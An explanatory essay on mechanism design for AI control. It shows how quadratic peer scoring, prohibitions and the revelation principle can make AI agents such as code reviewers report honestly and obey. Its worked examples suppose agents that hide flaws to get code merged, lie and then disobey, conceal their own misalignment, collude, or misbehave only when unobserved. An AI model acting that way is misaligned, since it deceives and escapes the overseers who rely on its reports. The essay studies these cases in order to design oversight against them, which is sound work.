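# Making several AI agents honest and cooperative by scoring what they believe about one another

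## The problem, and the ideas needed to follow it

Peer scoring rewards agents whose work nobody can check directly. The designer, meaning the person or organisation that sets the rules and rewards, asks each agent for a report. The designer then works out what an agent making that report would expect the others to report, and rewards it more the better this expectation fits what they do report. The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested people do what the rule-maker wants. Economists first developed it for bidders in auctions and for people giving opinions that no one can verify. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents whose goals and abilities the designer doesn't know. The paper shows that under certain conditions, honest reports and the actions the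 designer wants together form an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by departing from them while the others keep to them.

### Two reviewers and one piece of code

Two AI agents can review the same change to a program, each looking for flaws and returning a verdict of "fine" or "faulty". This already happens. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted 248,641 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) with at least one AI review, about 8.8% of the AI-written ones they could identify. On 4,773 of them, both the product that wrote the code and a different product left reviews. The data don't show whether humans also looked at the code.

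The designer in this case can check few or none of the verdicts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. The position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for letting an independent agent do the reviewing and bringing in a human only when the agent flags uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold. But then the human depends on the reviewing agent to raise the flag, and the agent may be biased toward approving. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that language models often rate the same action as safer and more correct when the conversation presents it as their own earlier output. Training could also have given a reviewer a general tendency to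 approve.

An obvious fix, rewarding the two reviewers when they agree, would discourage them from reporting flaws. Suppose half of all changes are sound, and on a sound change both reviewers find nothing. On a faulty change exactly one of them finds the flaw, and it is equally likely to be either. When one reviewer finds a flaw, the other has found nothing and, if honest, will say "fine". The first reviewer therefore gets the reward only if it also says "fine". Two reviewers that say "fine" to everything, without opening the file, would get the reward every time.

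Something close to this happens in training. With a majority-vote reward, a developer samples many answers from one model and rewards those that match the most common answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained a small general-purpose model this way on science questions. It improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining gained from the method. Adding randomness does not obviously help. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration which treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples but cannot overturn a wrong majority. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), by contrast, sets out to explain when majority votes can stand in for verification, though it describes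 as unsettled the question of when training without labels works. Agreement seems to be a decent signal when the majority is mostly right to begin with, but the designer of the code review cannot check whether it is.

The designer can instead ask each reviewer how likely the other is to say "fine". Of every four changes, a given reviewer finds nothing on three, on average: the two sound ones, and the faulty one where the other reviewer caught the flaw. A reviewer that found nothing should therefore put the chance of "fine" from an honest colleague at 2/3, while a reviewer that found the flaw should put it at 1. It may seem odd that the reviewer that found the flaw is more confident its colleague will pass the code, but the forecasts only have to differ for a truthful one to reveal what the reviewer saw. The designer can compare each forecast with the other reviewer's actual report without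 knowing anything about the code.

### Types, and beliefs about beliefs

Economists call everything private about an agent its *type*: what it wants, can do, knows, and believes about the other agents. For example, one reviewer's type might be that it found the flaw, would rather approve anyway, can run the test suite, and is sure the other reviewer missed the flaw.

A *first-order belief* is a belief about the world or about another agent's abilities and preferences, such as "this code is probably sound" or "the other reviewer can't follow concurrent code". A *second-order belief* is a belief about what another agent believes or will answer, such as "the other reviewer probably thinks the code is sound, and will say so". Chambers and Lambert (2018), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, use the same term for a person's belief about their own future beliefs. They explain that forecasting someone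 else is the easier case because the forecaster can't manipulate the other person's report. To the forecaster, that report is an observable event like tomorrow's rain, so the ordinary tools for scoring weather forecasts apply.

Beliefs can continue past the second order. The first reviewer may have beliefs about what the second believes about the first's beliefs, and so on. An agent's beliefs at all these levels form a *belief hierarchy*. The first level is a probability distribution over states of the world and the other agents' abilities and preferences. Each further level is a distribution over those same things together with the other agents' beliefs one level down. A hierarchy is *coherent* if its levels agree wherever they overlap. For example, if a reviewer gives the code a 2/3 chance of being sound at the first level, it must also give it 2/3 at the second, after summing over everything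 the other reviewer might believe.

John Harsanyi proposed in the 1960s to summarise an agent's infinite hierarchy of beliefs in its type. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 how to build a *universal type space*, which contains a type for every coherent hierarchy. Brandenburger and Dekel, in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, gave a more elementary construction and showed that a coherent type determines a belief over the other agents' types. The designer can therefore replace the hierarchy with one probability distribution per type. For the reviewer that found nothing, the distribution over its colleague's type is (2/3, 1/3), where the first number is the chance that the colleague found nothing. For the reviewer that found the flaw, it is (1, 0).

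Bergemann and colleagues treat this framework as a benchmark for very capable agents. They leave open whether current models hold beliefs of this depth, which experiments would have to test.

### Mechanisms, equilibrium, honesty and obedience

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns agents' reports into recommended actions and rewards. In the code review, each reviewer reports what it found, the mechanism recommends whether each one should approve the change, and the reward depends on the reports and on what the reviewers then do. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, each agent first learns its own type, then all agents report at once, and each receives a private recommendation. An agent may then learn more about the world before it acts. At the end, it gets its own private payoff from the outcome plus the mechanism's reward.

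A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each agent, that specify what the agent will report and do for every type it might have. Each plan must be the agent's best choice given its beliefs and the other agents' plans. In such an equilibrium, a reviewer that found a flaw might report it because no other choice would give it a higher expected reward, given what it expects its colleague to report.

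The designer hopes for an equilibrium in which every agent is honest and obedient. *Honesty* means reporting one's true type, and *obedience* means then taking the recommended action. An honest and obedient reviewer says it found the flaw, and withholds approval when told to. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honesty and obedience are each agent's best choice when the others are honest and obedient. Checking that an agent can't gain by lying alone or by disobeying alone is not enough, because it might still gain from a double deviation, which combines the two. For example, a reviewer might hide a flaw to get permission to merge the change, then use that permission against the mechanism's recommendation.

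Bergemann and colleagues prove a *revelation principle* for their setting. If an indirect mechanism can produce an outcome in equilibrium, then so can a direct one, in which agents are asked for their types outright and are honest and obedient. Considering only direct mechanisms therefore doesn't limit the outcomes a designer can achieve. They also interpret "report" broadly, to include scores on a pre-deployment evaluation, a proposed action waiting for approval, an interview, and a track record on probation, since the designer can condition on any of them.

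A mechanism can have several equilibria. *Partial implementation* means that at least one equilibrium gives the outcome the designer wants, and *full implementation* means that every equilibrium does. For example, a code review scheme can have one equilibrium in which both reviewers are honest and another in which both ignore the code and follow a fixed script. This scheme achieves only partial implementation. Bergemann and colleagues mostly settle for partial implementation and leave full implementation, which could deter collusion among agents, to future work. This leaves a gap, because a partial result doesn't establish which equilibrium the agents will play.

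### Paying for a forecast

The simplest way to score a forecast is by the probability it gave to what actually happened. *How to show a probabilistic model is better* (2015) calls this the naive scoring rule, and it rewards exaggeration. The reviewer that found nothing believes the probability of "fine" is 2/3. If it reports that belief, its expected score is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. If it claims to be certain of "fine", its expected score rises to 2/3.

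A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that a forecaster's expected score is highest when it states its true belief. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a rule as strictly proper when no other forecast does equally well. Chambers and Lambert trace the first two such rules to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. Brier wanted to grade weather forecasters without giving them a reason to hedge.

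The quadratic rule repairs the naive one by doubling the payment and charging for confidence. If the forecaster states the distribution q and the outcome x occurs, it earns

S(q, x) = 2q(x) − Σ q(y)²,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. Suppose the forecaster's true belief is p. Its expected score is the average of S(q, x) over x, weighted by p:

2 Σ p(x)q(x) − Σ q(x)².

Add Σ p(x)² and subtract it again. Three of the terms now make up a square, and the expected score becomes

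Σ p(x)² − Σ (p(x) − q(x))².

The forecaster cannot change the first sum, which depends only on its belief p. The second sum is the squared distance between p and the stated forecast q, and it is zero only when q = p. Stating anything other than its belief therefore worsens the forecaster's expected score by exactly that squared distance.

We can check this with the two reviewers. Let p = (2/3, 1/3), the belief of the reviewer that found nothing. Stating it scores 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 on average. Suppose the reviewer states (1, 0), the belief of a reviewer that found the flaw. It then scores 1 if the colleague says "fine" and −1 if not, which averages to 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The lie lowers its average score by 5/9 − 1/3 = 2/9, which equals the squared distance between the two beliefs, (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/9. A reviewer that found the flaw scores 1 by stating (1, 0) and 7/9 by stating (2/3, 1/3), so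 lying also lowers its score by 2/9. These numbers come from a two-agent example in Bergemann and colleagues, where the agents are labelled only H (here, found nothing) and L (found the flaw).

The symmetry is a general property of the quadratic rule, which penalizes mistaking p for q as much as mistaking q for p. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) recounts that Reinhard Selten derived the rule in 1998 from four axioms, one of which was a symmetry of this sort. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that must choose from a fixed set of forecasts does best to pick the one closest to the truth. This applies when the agent names a type and the designer looks up the belief that goes with it. *LLM eBay* (2026), which uses the rule in a marketplace for fine-tuned language models, includes a proof of this result.

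The main alternative to the quadratic rule is the logarithmic rule, which gives a score of ln q(x), the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, and reporting q while believing p lowers the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)). A quadratic score always lies between −1 and 1, but the logarithmic score falls to minus infinity when something happens that the forecaster called impossible. A reviewer with belief (2/3, 1/3) that stated (1, 0) would therefore face an infinite expected loss. This strongly deters false reports, but it is a problem if the reviewer has merely made a mistake.

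Both rules assume that the forecaster cares about the score and has no stake in the outcome. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) calls this assumption perhaps the biggest recognised pitfall of paying people for their beliefs. The reviewers do have a stake, since their reports help decide whether the code is accepted. If a reviewer values approval at more than 2/9 of a point, the current score may not be enough to keep that reviewer honest.

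### What it means for an AI system to want something

Saying that a reviewer "values approval" needs some defence when the reviewer is a language model. Bergemann and colleagues offer two main readings. On the literal reading, an AI system's preferences are whatever its training reinforced, even if nobody can say what that was. Training does this by making actions that earned high reward more likely and actions that earned little reward less likely. On the second reading, preferences are shorthand for consistent behaviour and need not describe anything inside the system. If a model's choices are stable and coherent enough, an observer can describe them as if the model were maximising some quantity. As evidence for this reading, they cite findings that GPT models often pass standard consistency tests in allocation problems, and that choices between pairs of options become more consistent as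 models get larger. They also concede that measured preferences can change with the prompt, so a claim about a model's preferences holds for a given set of instructions.

The second reading is enough for most of what follows. For the designer's purposes, a reviewer that reliably approves more often when approval brings it more reward behaves like one that wants the reward, even if it doesn't understand the scheme. If developers retrain or remove the models they catch misbehaving, the models that misbehave only when nobody is looking will tend to survive, and their behaviour will look strategic even if they have no strategy.

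## Building a reward from what agents report about one another

A reviewer that misreports what it found loses an average of 2/9 of a point on its peer score. If getting the code approved is worth more to it than that, it will lie. The designer can multiply the score until the expected loss from lying exceeds the gain, but also needs the reviewers to act as instructed after they report. Bergemann and colleagues address both problems with a single reward. Under some strong assumptions, they prove that it can support any rule for choosing actions that the agents can carry out, even one that every agent dislikes.

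### The order of play

The agents report their types at the same time, receive private recommendations, may learn more, and then act. The reward can depend on all the agents' reports and actions and on the *state*, which is the fact about the world that the designer cares about. In the code review, the state is whether the code is sound.

The designer never sees what the agents learn between reporting and acting, such as the result of a test run. Each recommendation is therefore a plan that covers everything the agent might learn, for example "approve if the tests pass, otherwise withhold approval". What an agent learns depends on its true type, even if it reported a different one. A reviewer that falsely claimed it couldn't run the test suite can still run it and act on the result.

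One reason to keep the recommendations private is that a designer never gains by telling agents more than they will use in choosing their actions, as Bergemann and Morris (2019) point out in *Information Design*, a survey of how to influence people by choosing what they learn. Extra information helps an agent work out when it would benefit from disobeying, and the designer then has to deter disobedience in those cases too.

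### Why it is enough to ask for types

Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a short proof of the revelation principle. This principle lets a designer consider only schemes that ask agents for their types and give them reason to be honest and obedient. The proof starts with any scheme and any equilibrium of it, including one in which the agents lie and ignore instructions. It then adds a trustworthy mediator who asks each agent in private for its true type. The mediator works out what each agent would have reported in that equilibrium, runs the original scheme on those reports, works out what each agent would then have done, and recommends that action. If the agents are honest with the mediator and follow its advice, the outcome is the same as before. An agent could do better by lying to the mediator only if it could have done better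 by changing its strategy in the original scheme, and in an equilibrium no agent can.

Suppose the reviewers in an approval queue always overstate their confidence by ten points because they expect the queue to discount it. The mediator would ask for their actual confidence and add the ten points itself.

The version that Bergemann and colleagues prove has to account for lies that agents are unable to tell. An agent can fail a test on purpose, but it can't pass one beyond its ability. The argument still works as long as a more capable agent can send every message that a less capable one could.

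The designer then has to choose rewards that satisfy a list of inequalities, one for each type and each way it could deviate.

### Lying first and disobeying afterwards

Economists call the problem of getting agents to share what they know *adverse selection*, and the problem of getting them to follow instructions when nobody can watch *moral hazard*. Checking for each one separately would miss double deviations, in which an agent both misreports what it knows and disobeys its instructions.

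Suppose a reviewer that found a flaw gets a private payoff of 1 from withholding approval, 0 from releasing the change to a few users as a trial, and 3 from merging it outright. If the reviewer reports the flaw, the mechanism recommends withholding approval and keeps the merge button locked. If the reviewer reports finding nothing, the mechanism recommends a trial and unlocks the button. A reviewer that tells the truth and obeys gets 1. If it lies and then obeys, it runs the trial and gets 0. If it tells the truth and then disobeys, the best it can do is run the trial, which also gives 0. But if it lies and then merges, it gets 3, so the mechanism fails even though it deters lying alone and disobeying alone.

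Bergemann and Morris show that whether double deviations (lying and then disobeying) matter can depend on how many options the agent has. In their example, a firm has private information about whether conditions are good, and a government that knows the true conditions recommends whether to invest. If the firm can only invest or not invest, ruling out lying alone and disobeying alone also rules out doing both. If it can also make a smaller investment with a better rate of return, ruling out double deviations requires extra constraints.

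Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2023), in *Coordination via Selling Information*, find the same problem in games such as competition between firms, where a seller of data knows the level of demand and recommends how much each firm should produce. A firm's best output depends on demand, its rivals' output and its own costs. If it overstates its costs, the seller recommends too little output for its true costs, so the firm will want to disobey and produce more. Bonatti and colleagues conclude that a designer can't study honesty and obedience separately. AI agents that write and run code usually have far more than two options, so a designer should expect double deviations from them too.

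### The reward, term by term

When an agent reports a type, the designer looks up two things that go with it: that type's belief β about the other agents' types, and that type's private payoff u. With two reviewers, β is a pair of probabilities. With more agents, it gives a probability to every combination of types that the others could have. If the others report the combination x, the agents take the actions a, and the state is θ, the agent's reward is

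r = Λ [2β(x) − Σ β(y)²] − u(a, θ),

where the sum runs over all combinations y. This formula applies if every agent has reported a type that the designer considers possible, and if the actions are *on target*, meaning that they could have resulted from everyone following the recommendations. Otherwise the reward is minus infinity.

The expression in brackets is the peer score. It is the ordinary quadratic rule for scoring forecasts, with the other agents' reports used as the outcome. The score scale Λ sets how much the peer score counts relative to everything else the agent cares about.

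Subtracting u(a, θ) from an honest agent's reward cancels its private payoff, so only the score is left and it no longer matters to the agent which actions the mechanism recommends. If the agent lies, the designer subtracts the wrong payoff, and the agent may gain the difference.

Bergemann and colleagues use a reward of minus infinity to represent a prohibited action. A developer could enforce a prohibition with a large enough fine or with permissions, since an agent without the credentials to merge code can't merge it.

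The prohibition doesn't always single out one action. If the plan is "approve if the tests pass, otherwise withhold approval", and the designer can't see the test results, then approving and withholding are both on target. A reviewer that likes approving could ignore a failed test without penalty. The subtraction removes this incentive by giving the reviewer the same total whichever on-target action it takes. Obeying is then among its best choices, which is all that an equilibrium requires. But because ignoring the test is equally good for the reviewer, a small error in the designer's estimate of u could make the reviewer prefer to disobey.

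The formula includes the state θ, which is a little awkward because peer scoring is meant for cases where nobody can check the answer. If a reviewer's private payoff depends on whether the code is really sound, say because developers will blame it for a later failure, the designer can't calculate the reward without knowing whether the code is sound. A designer who can measure the state and the actions exactly may not need peer scores. Bergemann and colleagues conclude, for a single agent, that such a designer can get its best outcome by setting a price for every pair of action and state. The peer reward is most useful when θ drops out of the formula, which happens if private payoffs depend only on actions and the reports alone determine which actions are on target. Both conditions hold in the two-agent example.

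### Why a large enough score keeps agents honest

The central result, Proposition 7 in the paper, requires at least two agents and a *separation condition*, under which any two types of the same agent must hold different beliefs about the others' types. For any rule that recommends actions the reported types can carry out, the peer reward then makes it an equilibrium for every agent to be honest and follow the rule, provided Λ is large enough.

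To prove this, suppose all the other agents are honest and obedient, and consider what one agent could gain by deviating.

If the agent is honest and obedient too, its private payoff cancels, and it gets Λ times its peer score, which is finite. Taking an off-target action brings minus infinity whatever the agent reported, and so does reporting a type that the designer considers impossible, so the agent can't gain by doing either.

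The only deviation left is to report another possible type and then take an action that is on target for that report. Under the quadratic rule, stating a false belief lowers the expected score by the squared distance between that belief and the true one. The *belief gap* δ is the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of any two types of the same agent. The score is weighted by Λ in the reward, so the lie reduces this part of the agent's expected reward by at least Λδ.

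But the agent may gain from the lie, because the designer subtracts the wrong payoff. The agent receives the payoff of its true type and gives up the payoff of the type it reported, so it keeps the difference. The *stakes bound* M is the largest this difference can be over all pairs of types, all states and all on-target actions, so the agent gains at most M from the lie.

Its net gain is therefore at most M − Λδ, which is zero or less whenever

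Λ ≥ M/δ.

This completes the proof. It covers double deviations, because M accounts for every on-target action that a lying agent might take, recommended or not, and every other action is prohibited. A lying agent also can't profit by claiming abilities it lacks. If the mechanism recommends an action the agent can't take, and the agent does something off target instead, the agent gets minus infinity.

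By this formula, the designer needs a larger score scale as beliefs become more alike. Because δ is a squared distance, halving the difference between two beliefs divides δ by four, so the scale must be four times as large.

The separation condition fails completely when agents' types are independent. Myerson describes a seller who values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at $100 or $20, with all four combinations equally likely. A mediator recommends trade whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, at a price halfway between the two. A seller who values the object at $0 makes $30 on average by telling the truth and $45 by claiming to value it at $80. The peer score can't remove this incentive, because both types of seller think the buyer is equally likely to have either value. They hold the same belief, so δ is zero. Myerson's remedy is to make trade less likely when a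 trader claims a value that would earn a better price. Traders then no longer gain by lying, but one time in twelve they miss a deal that would have benefited both.

### The two reviewers in full

In the code review, a type H reviewer found nothing and a type L reviewer found the flaw. Half of all changes are sound (θ = 1), and both reviewers of a sound change are H. The other half are faulty (θ = 0), and one reviewer of a faulty change is H and the other is L. An L reviewer therefore knows that the change is faulty, while an H reviewer puts the chance that it is sound at 2/3.

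Each reviewer can approve the change (action 1) or withhold approval (action 0). The designer gets 1 if both actions match the state, and 0 otherwise. In the paper's version, each reviewer gets a private payoff of 1 from approving, whether or not the code is sound. Without a mechanism, both would approve everything, and the designer would get 1/2 on average. The designer wants both to approve if both report H, and both to withhold approval otherwise.

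The squared probabilities in an H reviewer's belief about its colleague, (2/3, 1/3), add up to 5/9. A reviewer that reports H therefore scores 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 if its colleague reports H, and 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 if its colleague reports L. An L reviewer's belief is (1, 0), so a reviewer that reports L scores 2 − 1 = 1 if its colleague reports H, and 0 − 1 = −1 if its colleague reports L.

| Reviewer's own report | Colleague reports H | Colleague reports L |
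| --- | --- | --- |
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the colleague is honest, these scores average 5/9 for honesty and 1/3 for lying when the reviewer is H, as worked out earlier. When the reviewer is L, they average 1 for honesty and 7/9 for lying. The difference in both cases is 2/9, which is the belief gap δ.

This works only if the reviewers report at the same time. In the column where the colleague reports H, claiming to be L earns more than claiming to be H. So an H reviewer that saw its colleague report H first would claim to have found a flaw, and the designer would reject sound code. Myerson notes the same weakness in his trading example. Under his remedy, a seller who values the object at $0 will be honest if the buyer and seller report separately. But if the seller first learns that the buyer values the object at $100, the seller earns $50 by being honest and about $67 on average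 by claiming to value it at $80.

In this version, both types value approving equally, so a lying reviewer gains nothing from having its payoff miscounted. M is zero, and any positive Λ is enough. When reviewers are honest and obedient, the designer always gets 1.

The problem becomes harder if an L reviewer values approval at 2 while an H reviewer still values it at 1. This could happen if training rewarded the model for pushing difficult changes through. The two types' payoffs differ by 1 when they approve and by 0 when they don't, so M = 1. The formula gives Λ = 1 ÷ (2/9) = 4.5.

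An L reviewer that tells the truth scores 1, which is worth Λ. Both reviewers then withhold approval, so there is no private payoff to add or subtract. If it claims to be H instead, its score falls to 7/9. Since its colleague has also reported H, the mechanism recommends approval. The reviewer gets its private payoff of 2, but the designer subtracts only 1, because that is what approval would be worth to an H reviewer. The total is 7Λ/9 + 1. At Λ = 4.5, both totals equal 4.5.

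| True type | Average total if honest (Λ = 4.5) | Average total if lying (Λ = 4.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| L | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The L reviewer is indifferent between lying and telling the truth at exactly Λ = 4.5, so a cautious designer would set Λ a little higher. At Λ = 5, the reviewer gets 5 for telling the truth and about 4.89 for lying. In other examples, M/δ may be higher than necessary, because the pair of types with the closest beliefs may not be the pair with the most to gain from lying.

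Without the subtraction, an L reviewer would gain the full 2 by lying, and Λ would have to be at least 9. In this example, the subtraction halves the score that the designer needs.

The peer score makes the reviewers honest, but it doesn't make them withhold approval. An L reviewer that has reported truthfully has already earned its score, and it would still like to approve. Only the prohibition stops it. A fine would also do if it were larger than 2, which is the most a reviewer can gain by approving against the recommendation. The prohibition wouldn't be enough by itself, though, because an L reviewer could claim to be H and the mechanism would then recommend approval. The designer needs the score to get the right recommendation and the prohibition to get both reviewers to follow it. (Bergemann and colleagues also study coupled rewards, which steer agents without reports or prohibitions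 by tying each agent's reward to the gap between their actions.)

As written, the formula gives both reviewers a reward of minus infinity if either one deviates from the target behaviour. This doesn't affect the proof, which considers only one agent deviating at a time. But a designer using fines would punish an obedient reviewer for its colleague's behaviour. In the code review, the designer could fine only the reviewer that disobeyed without changing the incentives.

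### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because it assumes a lot:

- **There are finitely many types, actions and states.** The belief gap δ is then the smallest of a finite set of positive numbers, so it is positive itself, and M is finite. With infinitely many types, some beliefs could be so close together that no single Λ would be enough.
- **The designer knows what each type believes and wants.** It doesn't know which type it is facing, but it needs a complete table of beliefs and payoffs, because the reward uses both. The agents don't have to share a common prior with one another or with the designer. In the proof, they only have to be sure that the others' types are among those the designer considers possible.
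- **Rewards are free and unlimited.** This is more plausible for AI agents than for people, since a reward in training is only a number. But the agent has to care about that number in a way that trades off against its private payoff. The size of Λ means nothing until the designer knows how much a point of reward is worth to the agent.
- **The designer observes every action and can prohibit any of them.** If payoffs or on-target actions depend on the state, it has to observe the state too.
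- **An agent can report any type.** This assumption makes the designer's job harder, so it is harmless. If an agent can't fake some abilities, it has fewer lies to choose from, and the same argument still works.
- **Agents don't collude.** Each agent decides alone, taking the others' honesty as given. Two agents that agreed on a joint lie could do better than the proof allows for.
- **Partial implementation is good enough.** The proof doesn't rule out other, worse equilibria.
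- **The designer fixes the rules in advance and sticks to them.** The agents play once. If they expected the designer to use today's reports to set tomorrow's rewards, they would have a further reason to lie.

Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static and that a real designer might change the mechanism after seeing what agents do. Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, an economist's commentary on the paper, presses this point by contrasting the model's designer, whose beliefs are fixed from the start, with electricity market operators, who can revise the rules as conditions change. The criticism is fair, particularly for AI systems, because developers often retrain and replace models, and a table of beliefs that was accurate for one version may be wrong for the next.

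The requirement that the designer know the agents' beliefs seems the hardest to meet. Much of the result's power also comes from this requirement, as in Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean's 1988 work on auctions. Bergemann and colleagues, who cite that work as a model, present the peer reward as a benchmark and say they would also like mechanisms that depend less on the fine details of what agents believe about one another.

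## Checking that different agents hold different enough beliefs

A designer with a table of what each type believes should check the separation condition before working out any rewards, because if the condition fails, changing the score can't make up for it.

If the belief gap δ is zero, some agent has two types with the same belief about the other agents. Both types assign the same probabilities to the other agents' reports, so any payment based on those reports has the same expected value for both. This holds for the logarithmic and quadratic rules alike.

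A gap of zero between two types' beliefs is harmless unless the designer wants the types to act differently. Suppose two types of reviewer have both found a flaw and want the same things, but only one can run the test suite. Both hold the same belief about their colleague. If the designer wants both to withhold approval, it can treat them as one type.

### Side bets in auctions

The condition comes from auction theory. Many auction models assume that bidders' values are independent, like those of the traders in Myerson's example. A bidder can then usually keep some profit because the seller doesn't know how much more it would have paid. Economists call this profit an *information rent*.

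Crémer and McLean dropped the independence assumption in papers from 1985 and 1988. A bidder who values a painting highly probably expects others to value it highly too, and the seller can use this. Their 1988 paper, *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, gives the exact conditions under which a seller can earn as much as if it knew every bidder's value.

The seller can do this by attaching a side bet to each report a bidder might make. In the code review example, an H reviewer thinks its colleague will report H with probability 2/3, and an L reviewer is certain of it. Suppose a reviewer who reports H loses 1 point if the colleague reports H and wins 2 points if the colleague reports L. An H reviewer breaks even on average, but an L reviewer that claimed to be H would certainly lose 1 point. Suppose also that a reviewer who reports L scores 0 if the colleague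 reports H and loses 3 points if the colleague reports L. An honest L reviewer breaks even, but an H reviewer that claimed to be L would lose 1 point on average. The designer can scale up these bets until the expected loss from lying exceeds any possible gain. In an auction, the seller would then know each bidder's value and could charge the winner that full amount.

Pratt, Zeckhauser and Johnson (1990) extended the idea beyond auctions in *Efficiency Despite Mutually Payoff-Relevant Private Information*. In their model, people choose actions as well as messages, and one person's payoff can depend on what everyone else does and knows. They showed that payments can make the desired behaviour an equilibrium whenever the information available to the designer depends "however slightly" on all the relevant private information. Bergemann and colleagues prove a similar result for AI agents.

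In *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, McAfee and Reny (1992) found a necessary and sufficient condition for making information rents arbitrarily small, and concluded that these rents are an artifact of assuming that agents' private information is independent. They were uneasy about this because people do seem to profit from private information, and wrote that such results cast doubt on mechanism design as a model of real institutions.

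### Honesty requires less than full extraction

A seller needs more than distinct beliefs because bidders can decline to take part. Every type must expect at least to break even, and a seller that wants the whole surplus must leave every type with an expected gain of exactly zero. To make this possible whatever the bidders' values are, beliefs must satisfy *convex independence*, meaning that no type's belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of the same agent's other types. *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction* (Gizatulina and Hellwig, 2017) gives this condition as necessary and sufficient when there are finitely many types.

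Suppose an agent can be one of three types, with beliefs (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) about a peer that will make one of two reports. The squared distance from the middle belief to either of the others is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and between the outer two it is 2. The smaller of these is δ = 1/2, so the separation condition holds. Under the quadratic rule, an outer type scores 1 on average if it is honest and 1/2 if it claims to be the middle type. The middle type scores 1/2 if it is honest and 0 if it claims to be either of the others. If no type can gain more than 1 by lying, a score scale of Λ = 2 keeps them all honest.

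Convex independence fails, however, because (1/2, 1/2) is the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the middle type to break even on a bet, the bet must win as much on one of the peer's reports as it loses on the other. But each outer type is certain of one report, so one of them is certain to win. The bet therefore can't deter both outer types from claiming to be the middle type, so the designer has to pay them to be honest. If each could gain 1 by lying this way, the two payments must average at least 1.

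A seller would count these payments as lost revenue, but they cost a developer nothing if the reward is only a number used in training. The developer therefore needs the beliefs only to be distinct. This matters a lot in practice when the peer's report is yes or no, because the belief is then a single probability. With three or more types, one probability always lies between two others or equals one of them, so convex independence always fails, while separation fails only if two of the probabilities are equal.

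Ollár and Penta (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*, find a similar difference when the designer only partly knows agents' beliefs. Suppose the designer knows how an agent's expectation of some statistic of the others' types, such as their average, changes with the agent's own type, and that this expectation is nowhere constant. Payments can then make honesty an equilibrium for any rule the designer wants to apply. Agents still keep some rent, which shrinks as the designer learns more about their beliefs. But if there is one belief that every type of an agent might hold, payments based on beliefs don't help with honesty.

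### Two models that may be misaligned

Suppose a developer has trained two models and doesn't know whether either is aligned, meaning that it wants what the developer wants. The developer assigns probability 0.45 to both being aligned, 0.45 to both being misaligned, and 0.10 to exactly one being aligned, with each equally likely to be the aligned one. Each model knows whether it is aligned itself and otherwise shares the developer's beliefs.

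Each model is aligned with probability 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. An aligned model therefore assigns probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 to its peer being aligned, and a misaligned model assigns 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The beliefs are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so δ = 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. If the stakes bound M is 1, a score scale of about 0.78 is enough.

In this equilibrium, a misaligned model admits to being misaligned because it expects its peer to be misaligned too and to say so. If it expected the peer to claim to be aligned regardless of the truth, it would score better by making the same claim.

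The scheme depends on the correlation between the models. If each is aligned with probability 0.5 independently of the other, an aligned model and a misaligned one both give their peer a 0.5 probability of being aligned. Then δ is zero and no peer score can distinguish the two types. The table shows some cases with intermediate correlation, where each model is still aligned half the time.

| Chance that the models match | Beliefs that the peer is aligned | δ | Smallest Λ when M = 1 |
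| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0008 | 1,250 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | None is enough |

A developer might use models with different training so that they don't all fail together. But if this makes their alignment independent, a peer score can no longer get them to reveal it. A negative correlation would work as well as a positive one. If the models matched in alignment only 10% of the time, an aligned model would put the probability that its peer is aligned at 0.1, a misaligned model would put it at 0.9, and δ would again be 1.28.

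### When beliefs are almost the same

Passing the test by a small margin is not much better than failing it. Suppose one type assigns a probability of 0.66 to its peer being aligned and another type assigns 0.67. The gap δ is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. With M = 1, the formula Λ = M/δ gives a score scale of 5,000.

At that scale, the reward depends mostly on what the peer happens to report. An agent that believes 0.66 and reports it earns about 3,200 points more when the peer reports being aligned than when it doesn't. If the agent reports 0.67 instead, it gains 67 points when the peer reports being aligned and loses 133 when it doesn't. Given its own belief, the agent should expect to lose about 1 point by reporting 0.67 (0.66 × 67 − 0.34 × 133), which is just enough to cancel the most it could gain from lying.

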